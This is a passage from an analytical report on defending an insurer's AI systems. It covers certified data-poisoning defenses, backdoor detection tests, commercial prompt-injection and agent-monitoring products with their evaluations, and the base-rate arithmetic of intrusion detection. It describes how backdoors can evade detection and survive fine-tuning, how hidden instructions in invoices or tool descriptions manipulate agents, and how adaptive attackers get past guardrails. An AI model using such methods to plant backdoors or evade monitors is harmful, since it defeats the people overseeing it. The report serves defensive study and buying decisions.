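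The calculation assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test losses to be similar, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter to the model. It also assumes that the classifier is a simple type whose loss has no local minima worse than the global minimum, and that the attacker only adds examples and doesn't change existing ones.

On two image collections, the certified upper limits on the error rate with 30% poison were 7% for handwritten ones and sevens and 10% for pictures of dogs and fish. The filter in those tests knew the true average of each class, which a real filter has to estimate from data that may be poisoned. When Steinhardt and colleagues made the filter estimate the averages, they could still certify both collections with up to 5% poison. But at 30%, the poison shifted the averages and raised the error rate on the handwritten digits to 40%.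 Film reviews were much easier to attack, even when the filter knew the true averages. Adding 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, because text has many irrelevant features in which attackers can hide poison. The later attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* did even more damage.

This guarantee wouldn't help with the insurer's 100 photographs. The insurer's neural network isn't one of the simple classifiers the guarantee covers, and a classifier could misread every photograph containing a backdoor's trigger yet stay under the 7% limit on overall errors if such photographs were rare. The guarantee would be better suited to a simple program that sorts letters, but the limits are likely to be weaker for text.

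Another approach guarantees individual predictions without detecting the poisoned photographs. Engineers divide the training photographs among, for example, 100 classifiers and take a majority vote. Each poisoned photograph can corrupt at most one vote, so if "dent" beats "scratch" by 70 votes to 30, an attacker needs more than 20 poisoned photographs to be sure of reversing the result. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) is an example of this work. In the insurer's case, the 100 poisoned photographs could corrupt all 100 votes, so there would be no guarantee. Each classifier would also have only 100 photographs to learn from.

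### Poison strong enough to work

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue that any data poisoning strong enough to work can be detected. Their conformal separability test compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on suspect data.

For a given photograph, each model gives every possible label a *p*-value. This is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the photograph fits the label in question. Labels with a *p*-value above a threshold, such as 0.05, form the model's set of plausible answers. If the two models' sets have no label in common, the test raises an alarm. In this invented example, the photograph shows a dent:

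| Label | Clean model | Suspect model | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dent | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Scratch | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The clean model accepts only "dent" and the suspect model accepts only "scratch", so the alarm goes off. Each model's set of accepted labels leaves out the right label at most 5% of the time, so both sets should contain it at least 90% of the time, which should limit false alarms. This holds only if the photograph comes from the same kind of source as the reference examples. Honest photographs from a new region or of a new type of car might not meet this condition.

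The guarantee that the test catches poison follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack. An attack is effective if, on a photograph with the trigger, the clean model rules out the attacker's label and the suspect model accepts only that label. The sets of labels the two models accept therefore have nothing in common. The proof holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't cover an attack that changes the model's answer less decisively.

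In an experiment with 0.01% of a traffic-sign dataset poisoned, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, and the test missed 27.5% of the signs with the trigger. If the two measurements are comparable, roughly 15% of the signs with the trigger fooled the model and escaped detection. With 1% of the data poisoned, the test missed fewer than 2% of inputs with the trigger and had a false-alarm rate below 2%, both on that dataset and on CIFAR-10.

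At 1%, the insurer's batch is in the range where the test worked well. The insurer could run the test on the suspect photographs, since the poisoned ones contain the trigger, although the researchers used pictures that neither model had seen in training. The bigger problem is that the insurer has only 500 trusted photographs for training the clean model, while the clean model in the experiments learned from the full training set before it was poisoned. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data the test needs. The test is best suited to an owner who has a clean copy of a large dataset and suspects that someone has tampered with a later version.

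The test doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues' results, which assume an inspector who has no photographs with the trigger. The test uses such photographs, along with a clean model for comparison.

### A guarantee for single images

RPP, with which Lin and colleagues flag images whose predictions barely change under random noise, comes with a guarantee for each poisoned image. According to their theorem, detection is certain if the trigger's size, measured as a distance between pictures, is at least

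σ × (Φ⁻¹(*p* − *z*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is the probability of the attacker's label when the trigger is present, and *q* is an upper limit on how often the noisy image gets that label without the trigger. *z* is an upper limit on the triggered image's score, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve.

The theorem assumes that noise lowers the probability of the attacker's label. The preliminary classifier must also have learned the backdoor. The insurer needs clean images to set the threshold, and its 500 trusted photographs are enough, since Lin and colleagues used 100.

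The value of *z* is harder to obtain because the insurer doesn't know which images have a trigger. Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold instead. This seems to assume what the theorem is supposed to prove, since the method already detects any triggered image that scores below the threshold. A large trigger could be so fragile that slight noise breaks it, and the image would then score like a clean one.

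If the formula holds, the guarantee is much weaker when classes are uneven in size. Lin and colleagues report thresholds of about 0.5 for classes of equal size and about 0.001 when the largest class is 200 times the size of the others. With σ = 1, *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.10, the guarantee requires a trigger of at least 1.26 in the first case and 3.57 in the second. The insurer can't calculate the minimum for its own batch without knowing the trigger. An attacker can choose a smaller trigger and poison more images to compensate, as one of the informed attackers in Lin and colleagues' tests did.

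A second theorem limits the expected rate of false alarms. With 100 clean images and a target of 5%, the limit is about 6%, or some 590 of the insurer's 9,900 good photographs. Measured rates reached 31.2%, and at that rate the insurer would lose about 3,090 good photographs. Chance variation in the choice of 100 images would rarely push the rate above 12%, so the theorem's conditions probably didn't hold in those tests. One reason may be that the preliminary classifier had trained on the images under inspection, which could make its predictions more stable for them than for the clean images used to set the threshold.

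### Which results apply to screening a customer's data

A security company that scans the insurer's training photographs is looking for changes made by an attacker who can alter only the data. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs don't apply to that attacker, and neither does Tramèr's theorem, which concerns altered inputs to a trained classifier, so none of them rules out a filter that finds most poisoned photographs. The evidence that data filters fail comes from experiments with particular filters and attacks.

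Tramèr's theorem applies if the company also screens claim photographs as they arrive, at least for small changes to digital files. It is much less relevant to letters and prompts, because it is useful when a small change should leave the right answer the same, and adding one sentence can turn a harmless invoice into an attack.

Goldwasser and colleagues' results matter most when the insurer gets its model from someone else, because no feasible amount of outside testing can rule out a signature backdoor, though reading the weights might reveal one. Kaneko also cites a 2025 proof by Christiano and colleagues that, under a strong cryptographic assumption, attackers who choose a model's behaviour directly can build backdoors whose triggers no efficient detector can reliably recognise as they arrive.

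Many companies combine the two situations by taking a ready-made model and fine-tuning it on their own data. Screening that data protects only the fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, does not change it. A signature backdoor in the original model could therefore survive fine-tuning on clean photographs.

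## What the commercial products contain and how they have been tested

The insurer can buy a detector from several kinds of company. HiddenLayer sells only AI security. It still seems to be independent, since *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reported a new investment round in September. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco are older security companies that have added AI products. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google offer filters alongside the language models they host. Lakera specialises in detecting prompt injection.

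Product names change quickly, so a buyer should check which product an older test refers to. HiddenLayer has called its detector Machine Learning Detection and Response, then AI Detection and Response, and now AI Runtime Security. CrowdStrike (2025) launched its product in December as Falcon AI Detection and Response, and now sells Falcon Guardian. CrowdStrike (2026) also plans to buy Fiddler AI, which makes software for monitoring agents.

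### What each product inspects

The table covers what HiddenLayer and CrowdStrike disclose in the documents discussed below. The last row relies on a competitor's description.

| Product or component | What it inspects | Method named | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer model scanner | Model files | Search for malicious code, unsafe dependencies and tampering | None given |
| HiddenLayer query monitoring | Series of inputs and predictions | Distances between inputs, comparison with usual traffic | None given |
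| HiddenLayer prompt detector | Prompts and documents | Classifier trained on prompt datasets | None given |
| HiddenLayer agent monitoring | Agents' sessions and tool calls | None given | None given |
| CrowdStrike prompt detector | Prompts and documents | Its own SafeMind models, plus examples from the customer | 99% detection, no false-alarm rate |
| CrowdStrike tool and skill detectors | Tool descriptions and agents' add-on skills | Adjustable similarity and detection scores | None given |
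| CrowdStrike Agent Insider Threat Detection | Agents' actions | Learned model of each agent's normal behaviour | None given |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Content Safety, Lakera Guard | Prompts | Separate checks for attacks and for harmful content | Measured by a competitor, below |

Neither HiddenLayer nor CrowdStrike describes a filter that would look for poisoned photographs in the insurer's training set. In its platform datasheet, HiddenLayer presents working without "access to sensitive training data" as an advantage. The platform does list the datasets used to build a model and tracks the model's history from training through fine-tuning. Once somebody had identified a bad batch of data, these records could help an investigator find the models it affected.

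In another datasheet, HiddenLayer claims to protect against data poisoning while observing only a model's numerical inputs. This is possible if attackers send the poisoned data to a deployed model that keeps learning from its users, as Gmail's spam filter did. But a repair shop's photographs go straight into the insurer's training set without being sent to the deployed model as queries, so a product that monitors only queries can't flag them.

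CrowdStrike's *Prompt Rules* lists twelve detectors, all of which examine requests to an AI system or its responses. In *Prisma AIRS*, Palo Alto Networks promises more broadly to secure "all AI agents, apps, models and data", but that phrase leaves unclear whether the product looks for poisoned training data. An insurer that follows InfoQ's advice to turn to AI security companies for protection against poisoning may therefore find that they don't clean its training data.

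Scanning model files is a different service from detecting manipulated inputs. Announcing a partnership with the data company Databricks, HiddenLayer (2026) said that it checks models for malicious code, vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and tampering before customers deploy them. These checks matter because some file formats can run hidden code as soon as a program loads the model. A search for malicious code would not find a backdoor learned from poisoned photographs, because such a backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

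The companies may be right to prioritise model files. In a HiddenLayer (2026) survey of 250 IT and security managers, malware in public collections of models and code was the most commonly cited source of AI breaches, at 35%. But HiddenLayer sells a scanner for this malware, and 31% of the organisations didn't know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the previous year. A poisoned training set might be especially easy to overlook because it leaves no malicious program behind.

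### HiddenLayer's query monitoring

HiddenLayer's founders used to work at Cylance, an antivirus company whose software relied on machine learning. According to Dark Reading's *Startup Aims to Secure AI Machine Learning Development*, outside researchers added text from a video game to malicious programs and got Cylance's software to classify 84% of them as harmless. HiddenLayer's future founders led Cylance's response.

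Avendano (2022), in *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response*, described how the company's first product monitored a model:

1. The customer installs a small program around the model.
2. For each request, the program sends HiddenLayer the model's prediction and its input vector, which is the list of numbers the model receives after other software has converted the photograph or text.
3. HiddenLayer's servers measure distances between the inputs that one requester sends over time. They also compare sequences of inputs and predictions with other sequences to find unusual traffic, either from one customer or overall.
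4. If the traffic looks suspicious, the customer's security staff receive an alert.
5. The staff can slow down or block the requester, alter the scores the requester sees, redirect the traffic or investigate by hand.

This is a form of stateful detection. Attackers could get around the per-requester distances by spreading their queries over many accounts, as with Chen and colleagues' detector. Comparing overall traffic would probably help only if the attackers' queries made up a noticeable share of it.

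HiddenLayer runs the detector on its own servers partly to hide its methods from attackers, but an attacker whose account is blocked still learns that the last few queries were too suspicious.

Avendano used freely available tools to attack four kinds of model: a malware detector, an image classifier, a credit-card fraud detector and a model that the attacker wanted to copy. The attack on the malware detector set off "a flurry of alerts". For the other three, Avendano explained how monitoring could detect the attack but didn't report how many alerts it produced. Avendano also didn't report false-alarm rates or include an attacker who tried to avoid the monitor.

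In its Databricks announcement, HiddenLayer still listed model theft and "adversarial ML techniques" among the threats its software identifies. It didn't name the detection methods, so the current product may work differently from the one Avendano described.

### The prompt detectors

HiddenLayer's prompt detector is a conventional attack classifier. According to HiddenLayer's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company trained it on a mixture of public and private datasets, and it mainly looks for prompts similar in meaning to those in the datasets. It treats all input as text and uses the same model for direct and indirect injections.

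A detector that ignores where an input came from can't use the main clue in the insurer's doctored invoice. Biswas found the same weakness in open detectors. HiddenLayer's description alone doesn't show whether its classifier misses as many attacks as those detectors did.

The company trains the detector to find injections in seven languages: English, German, Italian, Spanish, French, Korean and Japanese. The detector also processes text in other languages, but the company doesn't measure how well it works in them. An insurer with Polish- or Arabic-speaking customers would have to test the detector in those languages itself.

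A detector's settings can matter as much as its model. Until April 2025, HiddenLayer's Quick Scan option checked only the first 512 tokens of a prompt, according to the company's *AI Detection & Response Release Notes* (2025). An injection near the end of a long prompt would have gone unchecked, however good the classifier was. Quick Scan now checks the whole prompt but takes longer on long ones.

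CrowdStrike advertises that *Falcon Guardian* detects 99% of prompt attacks with a delay of 100 milliseconds or less, and a footnote attributes both figures to internal benchmark testing. It gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't describe the attacks, so the insurer can't tell how well the detector would work on its own mail. Meta's own figure for PromptGuard 2 was a poor guide to its performance in Fomin's test.

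CrowdStrike's customers can improve its prompt detector by supplying examples of harmless and malicious prompts. This could reduce false alarms on an insurer's unusual letters, though Shire and Kim found that extra examples helped mainly with similar text. Several of CrowdStrike's other detectors have a slider for the threshold, but the settings listed for the prompt detector don't include one.

Detecting an attack also doesn't always stop it. Many of CrowdStrike's rules for software on employees' computers only record an alert and let the request proceed. A test that counts detections would overstate the protection in those cases, unless somebody reads the alert and acts in time.

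### Detectors that watch an agent's actions

An attack that gets past a prompt detector may still be visible in the agent's later actions. In March, HiddenLayer (2026) added features that reconstruct an agent's sessions, including its tool calls, and are meant to detect multi-step attacks. HiddenLayer doesn't explain in the announcement how the detection works or how often it fails.

CrowdStrike's detector checks the tools that AI agents use. Many agents find these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. Each tool comes with a written description that the model reads, and an attacker can hide instructions in it. The detector looks for such instructions and for tools that share another tool's name or closely copy its description.

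Most of the products described so far look for signs of known attacks. Agent Insider Threat Detection, which CrowdStrike (2026) announced for the last quarter of 2026, is anomaly detection in the strict sense. It learns how each agent and the person running it normally behave, then flags departures from that pattern even if the agent has broken no rule. CrowdStrike argues that a manipulated agent might take only permitted actions, so a list of forbidden ones wouldn't catch it.

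A detector like this should flag the insurer's assistant if it normally drafts replies and one day exports 5,000 customer addresses. The doctored invoice is harder to catch because the assistant approves honest claims every day and one more approval looks normal. The detector would have to determine that this approval was unjustified. New agents could also cause false alarms until the detector has processed enough of their ordinary work. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no error rates.

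### A comparison by the maker of DKnownAI Guard

In April 2026, the Beijing company that makes DKnownAI Guard compared it with three rivals. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, took 1,018 prompts from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests. They read every prompt and relabelled 166 as harmless, which left 852 that a product should block. They then sent all 1,018 prompts to each of the four products.

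| Product | What counted as an alarm | Prompts to block, flagged (of 852) | Harmless, flagged (of 166) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | Any of three risk labels | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | High-confidence results only | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Any attack or content filter | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | A detected attack, or any harmful content above zero severity | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

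AWS missed 109 of these particular prompts and Azure missed 137, while DKnownAI missed 30 and Lakera missed 40. This is reasonable evidence of a real difference on prompts like these, because a gap that large is very unlikely to come from chance in which prompts the researchers drew.

DKnownAI's lead over Lakera is much less certain. The difference is 10 prompts out of 852, which could be chance if the two products missed mostly different prompts, and Li and colleagues don't report how many prompts both missed. The differences in false alarms are also small. DKnownAI flagged one fewer harmless prompt than AWS and eight fewer than Azure.

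The thresholds weren't comparable either. Lakera's results counted as alarms only at fairly high confidence, while for Azure the slightest sign of harmful content was enough. Azure's permissive threshold should have raised both its detection rate and its false alarms, so it doesn't explain why Azure caught the fewest attacks. But Lakera might have caught more attacks than DKnownAI, with more false alarms, if its lower-confidence results had counted.

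The 96.5% also covers more than prompt injection. The test combined attacks on an agent with requests for harmful content such as hate speech, and it counted either kind of alarm as a detection, whichever kind of prompt triggered it. A product could score well by recognising violent language while missing subtle injections. The results aren't broken down by type, so the insurer can't tell how any of the four products would handle an instruction hidden in an invoice.

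The sample is even less informative about everyday false alarms. All 166 harmless prompts came from datasets whose creators had labelled them malicious or harmful, so they are borderline cases. Ordinary letters would probably cause far fewer alarms. DKnownAI's false-alarm rate of 9.6% is also imprecise because it is based on only 166 prompts, and any rate between about 6% and 15% would fit the data.

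The company that makes one of the products also decided which prompts were harmless. It doesn't give its annotators' agreement rate or say whether it used any of the eight datasets in training. Any of the four products could have an advantage on datasets used in its training, as Fomin's probes did.

HiddenLayer sells a detector itself, but its *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* raises similar objections to public datasets in general. It warns that these datasets quickly go out of date because detector makers train on them, which inflates detection rates. Some also label merely offensive questions as attacks. Others come from hacking contests, where players try to make a model produce a set phrase, which no real attacker of an insurer would be trying to do. One of the eight datasets in the DKnownAI comparison consists of toxic questions, and another comes from an online game.

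HiddenLayer supported part of this criticism with a small experiment. It sent prompts from four datasets to three language models and counted how often the models refused to answer. The models refused prompts from one large hacking contest much less often than malicious prompts from better datasets. That fits HiddenLayer's view that the contest prompts are mostly too weak to be dangerous. But the company admits that refusals are an imperfect measure, because a model also doesn't refuse when an attack succeeds.

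### Palo Alto Networks' test of three cloud platforms

Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, tested the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms before 10 March 2025. The company's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* doesn't name the platforms. The researchers used the same language model on each, switched on every relevant filter and chose the strictest settings.

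They sent 1,000 harmless prompts, including general questions, mathematics problems and requests to review computer code, and 123 jailbreaks from a public benchmark, chosen because each had previously worked on a language model. The last two columns show what the same error rates would mean for an insurer that receives 10,000 prompts a day, 10 of them attacks.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Jailbreaks blocked (of 123) | Attacks blocked per day | Honest prompts blocked per day |
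|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 | 9 | 60 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 | 9 | 1,309 |

Platform 3 blocked only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but over 20 times as many harmless prompts. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were on mathematics questions and 25 were on code reviews. Platforms 1 and 2 blocked no harmless prompts other than code reviews.

The platforms' strictest settings evidently differ widely in how strict they are. Platform 1 might have caught as many jailbreaks as Platform 2 if it had offered a stricter setting, and Platform 3 might have done well with a more relaxed one. The test compares what customers get when they choose the strictest settings available. To show which detector is best at telling attacks from harmless prompts, it would have to compare them at the same false-alarm rate.

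The platforms also have filters that check the language model's answers. These caught two harmful responses on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. The model had refused many of the jailbreaks, so there was often no harmful response to catch. A jailbreak that gets past the first filter can therefore still fail.

Palo Alto Networks sells products that compete with these filters, though hiding the platforms' names reduced its opportunity to damage a particular rival. The bigger limits are the test's choice of attacks and its age. It used only public jailbreaks, did not adapt them to the filters, and included no injections hidden in documents. It is also more than a year and a half old, so the filters may have changed.

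Google's Model Armor has faced attackers who did adapt, as one of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues usually got past.

### NSS Labs' test framework

Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reported that in March the testing company NSS Labs published a framework for judging these products, with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. F5 makes software and equipment for delivering and protecting applications.

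The framework covers detecting threats in the input, keeping confidential data out of the output, and controlling agents. It calls for independent tests with hostile inputs under realistic conditions, and for plans for when a safeguard fails. Buyers are supposed to ask who tested a product, how, and under what conditions.

These are sensible questions, and a shared method would make results easier to compare than those of the two tests above. NSS Labs also argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic tests of this kind, but Knowles's report gives no figures for that claim and no scores for individual products. AWS and Microsoft sell filters that such tests would cover. Their involvement could help the framework become widely used, but it also gives them an interest in what counts as a pass. It therefore matters who chooses the attacks and whether results are published when a sponsor's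 product does badly.

### The companies' case

One advantage security companies have over the researchers whose detectors appear in published tests is data from live systems. HiddenLayer stores the prompts that customers send to its hosted service and uses them to improve its detector. Customers who run the software themselves can turn this off. Real traffic could teach a detector what ordinary business letters look like and so correct the sort of error that Fomin's probe made on the Enron emails. It is less useful for attacks that nobody notices, because they are not labeled as attacks and may look like harmless text.

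Companies can also update a detector quickly. HiddenLayer released three new versions of its prompt classifier between March and June 2025, and one added protection against a newly published way of bypassing such filters. Lapine (2026) announced in *Model Updates* that a new version of CrowdStrike's detector raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts containing words such as "ignore" and was better at detecting disguised attacks. Customers got the new version automatically.

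Companies can fairly object that academic tests usually give the attacker unlimited time against a detector that never changes. They update their detectors, so an attack that works in March may fail in June. However, they give no figures for these improvements, and an update doesn't help customers who have already been attacked. Updates also mean that earlier test results may no longer apply.

The strongest argument for the commercial products may be that they combine several controls. CrowdStrike executive Daniel Bernard (2026) said that "guardrails alone won't stop an adversary". CrowdStrike combines its prompt detector with checks on tools, monitoring of agents and a switch that shuts an agent down. An attacker has to write an injection that gets past the prompt detector and leads to actions that get past the other controls.

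In Meta's tests, 1.8% of attacks succeeded with PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck both running. If the two had failed independently, about 1.2% would have succeeded, so combining them gave most of the benefit expected from independent detectors, at least against attackers who didn't adapt. Two detectors that process the same text and were trained on the same datasets would be more likely to miss the same attacks.

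Avendano also argues for monitoring because making a model more robust often makes it slower or less accurate. Chen and colleagues' classifier did lose accuracy on unaltered pictures when they trained it on adversarial examples. A monitor doesn't change the classifier's answers, but its false alarms still inconvenience honest customers.

Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* criticises the industry's claims but still recommends buying these products, calling them a valuable layer of defence. It reports that none of the products Mindgard has tested for customers withstood attackers who adapted. Mindgard earns its money from such tests and gives no figures, but its experience matches what Nasr and colleagues found.

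### How a buyer could test a product

Mindgard reports that sellers routinely claim detection rates of 95% to 98% or more. To judge such a claim, the insurer would need test results at a fixed threshold, on its own harmless traffic, on attacks from sources the seller hasn't used, and against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

The threshold has to stay the same throughout the test. Otherwise a seller can report the detection rate at a sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate at a relaxed one. The insurer could decide to tolerate false alarms on 0.5% of its mail, choose a threshold that meets that limit on one month's letters, and then measure both error rates on later letters. If the product doesn't let customers change the threshold, the insurer can still measure both rates at the setting it will use.

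Harmless traffic is the easiest part to obtain. Many products can record alerts without blocking anything, so the insurer could run one on its incoming mail for a few weeks. Because attacks are rare, nearly all the alerts will be false, and staff need to read only the flagged letters. If a detector flags none of 300 harmless letters, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the detector's false-alarm rate is below 1%. The same confidence in a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 letters with no flags. The insurer would need to count photographs, letters and web pages separately.

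Testing with new attacks takes more work. The insurer should ask which datasets the seller used in training, leave those out of the test, and commission attacks aimed at its own assistant. Some of these attacks should be placed at different points in real invoices and claim letters. A hundred attacks give only a rough estimate, since a product that catches 95 of them could have a true detection rate from about 89% to 98%. The test should also record whether the assistant followed each injection the detector missed.

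For the adaptive test, someone independent of the seller should be able to submit an attack, see whether it gets through and try again. The most useful result is the share of attacks that succeed within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If success takes hundreds of attempts, the insurer can combine the detector with a limit on the number of claims per account, but that limit won't help much if success takes only three.

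The insurer would have to repeat these tests because the detectors keep changing, and it should record the version each time. It should also write new attacks for each round. HiddenLayer's terms let the company use prompts sent to its hosted service to improve the detector, so the attacks from one test may be in the training data by the next.

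## How intrusion detection in networks compares

Security companies looked for attacks hidden in ordinary computer traffic long before they sold detectors for AI systems. An intrusion detection system is software that watches a network or computer for signs of attack. Designers of these systems have struggled since the 1980s with rare attacks, frequent false alarms and attackers who study the detector.

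### Profiles and signatures

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, Dorothy Denning (1987) proposed an early general design for anomaly detection on computers. She assumed that someone who breaks into a computer will use it abnormally. In her design, software reads audit records, which log who did what to which file or program, and builds a profile of each user's normal activity, such as the usual number of failed password attempts.

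In one version, the profile is a mean and a standard deviation, and a value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean raises an alarm. This is the score |*x* − μ| / σ again. Denning noted that at most 1/*d*² of the values can lie that far from the mean, however they are distributed. With *d* = 4, this limits false alarms to 6.25%, or 62,500 in a million harmless records, though the real rate is usually much lower.

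Signature detection starts from a known attack. An analyst finds a pattern that appears in the attack but rarely in harmless traffic, such as a request for a file that no ordinary visitor needs. The security company sends the pattern to its customers, whose software checks all traffic for it. When the software raises an alarm, it can also identify the attack.

As Axelsson (2000) explains in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, signature detection has difficulty with attacks that nobody has described yet and needs frequent updates. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks and employees who abuse their legitimate access, but an attacker may gradually train it to treat harmful activity as normal.

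Classifiers that screen prompts fall between signature matching and anomaly detection, because they learn from known attacks but don't require an exact match. They can catch reworded attacks that a signature would miss, but they also raise more false alarms on harmless text that uses similar words.

### Why signatures came to dominate

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why companies rarely used anomaly detection in their networks despite more than two decades of research. Almost all the systems in daily use relied on signatures, even though machine learning was already working well in spam filters and product recommendations. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, while an anomaly detector learns only what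 is normal and has to treat everything else as suspicious.

They also gave reasons specific to networks. Errors do more harm there than in many other uses of machine learning. An online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an expert's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

Harmless traffic also varies enormously. The volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can change greatly within minutes. Totals over several hours are steadier, but a small attack hardly changes them. The factory-inspection detectors that failed on street scenes had a similar problem, because they worked only when normal pictures looked alike.

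Researchers who studied intrusion detection had little realistic data. Companies seldom publish their network traffic because it contains private information, and many studies relied on simulated traffic from the late 1990s. Researchers who study AI systems have many public datasets, but an insurer's letters and claim photographs are as private as its network traffic, so tests on them are just as rare.

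Finally, an anomaly alarm is hard to interpret. Unusual traffic may come from an attack, a new program or a broken machine, and the analyst has to find out which. With a signature alarm, the analyst at least knows what to look for. If the insurer's detector flags a letter because its embedding is unusually far from the average, the claims handler still doesn't know whether the letter contains an injection, concerns a rare kind of accident or is badly scanned.

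Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow task and to work out why a detector succeeds or fails, and did not conclude that anomaly detection was useless. For the insurer, a narrow task might be modelling the invoices from one repair shop, which vary much less than the insurer's post as a whole.

Security vendors have since almost universally adopted machine learning against malware, according to BlackBerry (2019), which owned the antivirus company Cylance. This still fits Sommer and Paxson's argument fairly well, because malware classifiers typically learn from labelled examples of both harmful and harmless files.

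### When almost every input is harmless

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, 100 of which are attacks. If its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts, it raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

In general, if *b* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

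share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 0.0001. People tend to overlook *b* and assume that an alarm from a "95% accurate" detector is probably right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The table shows how the result changes with the two error rates.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms, 95% detection | Real alarms, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
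| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90.5% | 83.3% |

Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching additional attacks. Even if the detector in the top row caught every attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half its alarms to be real, a detector that catches 95% of attacks can flag only 95 harmless prompts a day, or about 1 in 10,500. In Fomin's tests, PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, about 40 times that rate.

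Axelsson made this argument for a small computer installation that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belonged to an attack. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best signature detector came close to meeting the requirement. The evidence was thin, because only one study of anomaly detectors was suitable and the main test of signature detectors used simulated traffic. In that test, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. There was no matching rise in false alarms, but Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless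 traffic had stayed much the same between training and testing.

The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1% of the million prompts were attacks, as might happen on a public chatbot that people enjoy trying to break, the original detector would catch 9,500 attacks and raise 9,900 false alarms, so almost half its alarms would be real. A detector that works acceptably for a chatbot company could therefore overwhelm an insurer with false alarms, even with the same error rates.

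Rare attacks can also make a detector look better than it is. In the original example, only 5 of the 989,906 prompts that pass the detector are attacks, so more than 99.999% of the passed prompts are harmless, but 99.99% of all prompts were harmless before screening. Software that never raised an alarm would also classify 99.99% of prompts correctly, so a seller's claim of high overall accuracy means little when attacks are this rare.

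### What an alarm costs

At two minutes each, the 10,094 daily alarms would take 336 hours to read, which is full-time work for 42 analysts. Most network alarms go to an analyst or to another program that sorts them. A prompt filter usually has to act before the language model replies, so it often blocks the prompt without human review. A filter for training data usually discards the examples it flags.

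These actions have very different costs. In the worked case there are about 105 false alarms for each attack caught, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if stopping an attack saves more than about 105 times the cost of a false alarm. The next table applies this to invented costs. The first row is slightly higher because the analyst also has to read the real alarms.

| What happens after an alarm | Cost of one false alarm | Acting pays if an attack would cost more than |
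|---|---|---|
| An analyst reads the prompt | £1 | £106 |
| The system refuses a customer | £20 | £2,105 |
| The filter discards a training example | 1p | £1.05 |

On these figures, the insurer should accept many more false alarms when it cleans training data than when it screens customers, and may want different thresholds for the same kind of detector. But the penny is an average, and discarding one of only three photographs of a vintage car might matter more than discarding one of 5,000 photographs of dented doors. A filter that catches 95 of 100 poisoned examples also leaves five in the training set, while a blocked prompt does no further harm.

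The analyst's row assumes that people keep reading carefully. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He also recalled an old observation that intruders do better against burglar alarms during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and may ignore a real one.

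*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before acting on an alarm. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only attacks. With the same detector, an account that causes one alarm has about a 1% chance of being an attacker's. If its next prompt also causes an alarm, the chance rises to about 47%, then to almost 99% after a third in a row.

That calculation assumes false alarms are independent, which is often untrue. A claimant's lawyer whose letters regularly contain words such as "disregard" could set off the same classifier every time. Waiting also gives an attacker a chance to succeed, so it suits query monitoring better than prompt injection detection, where one attempt may be enough.

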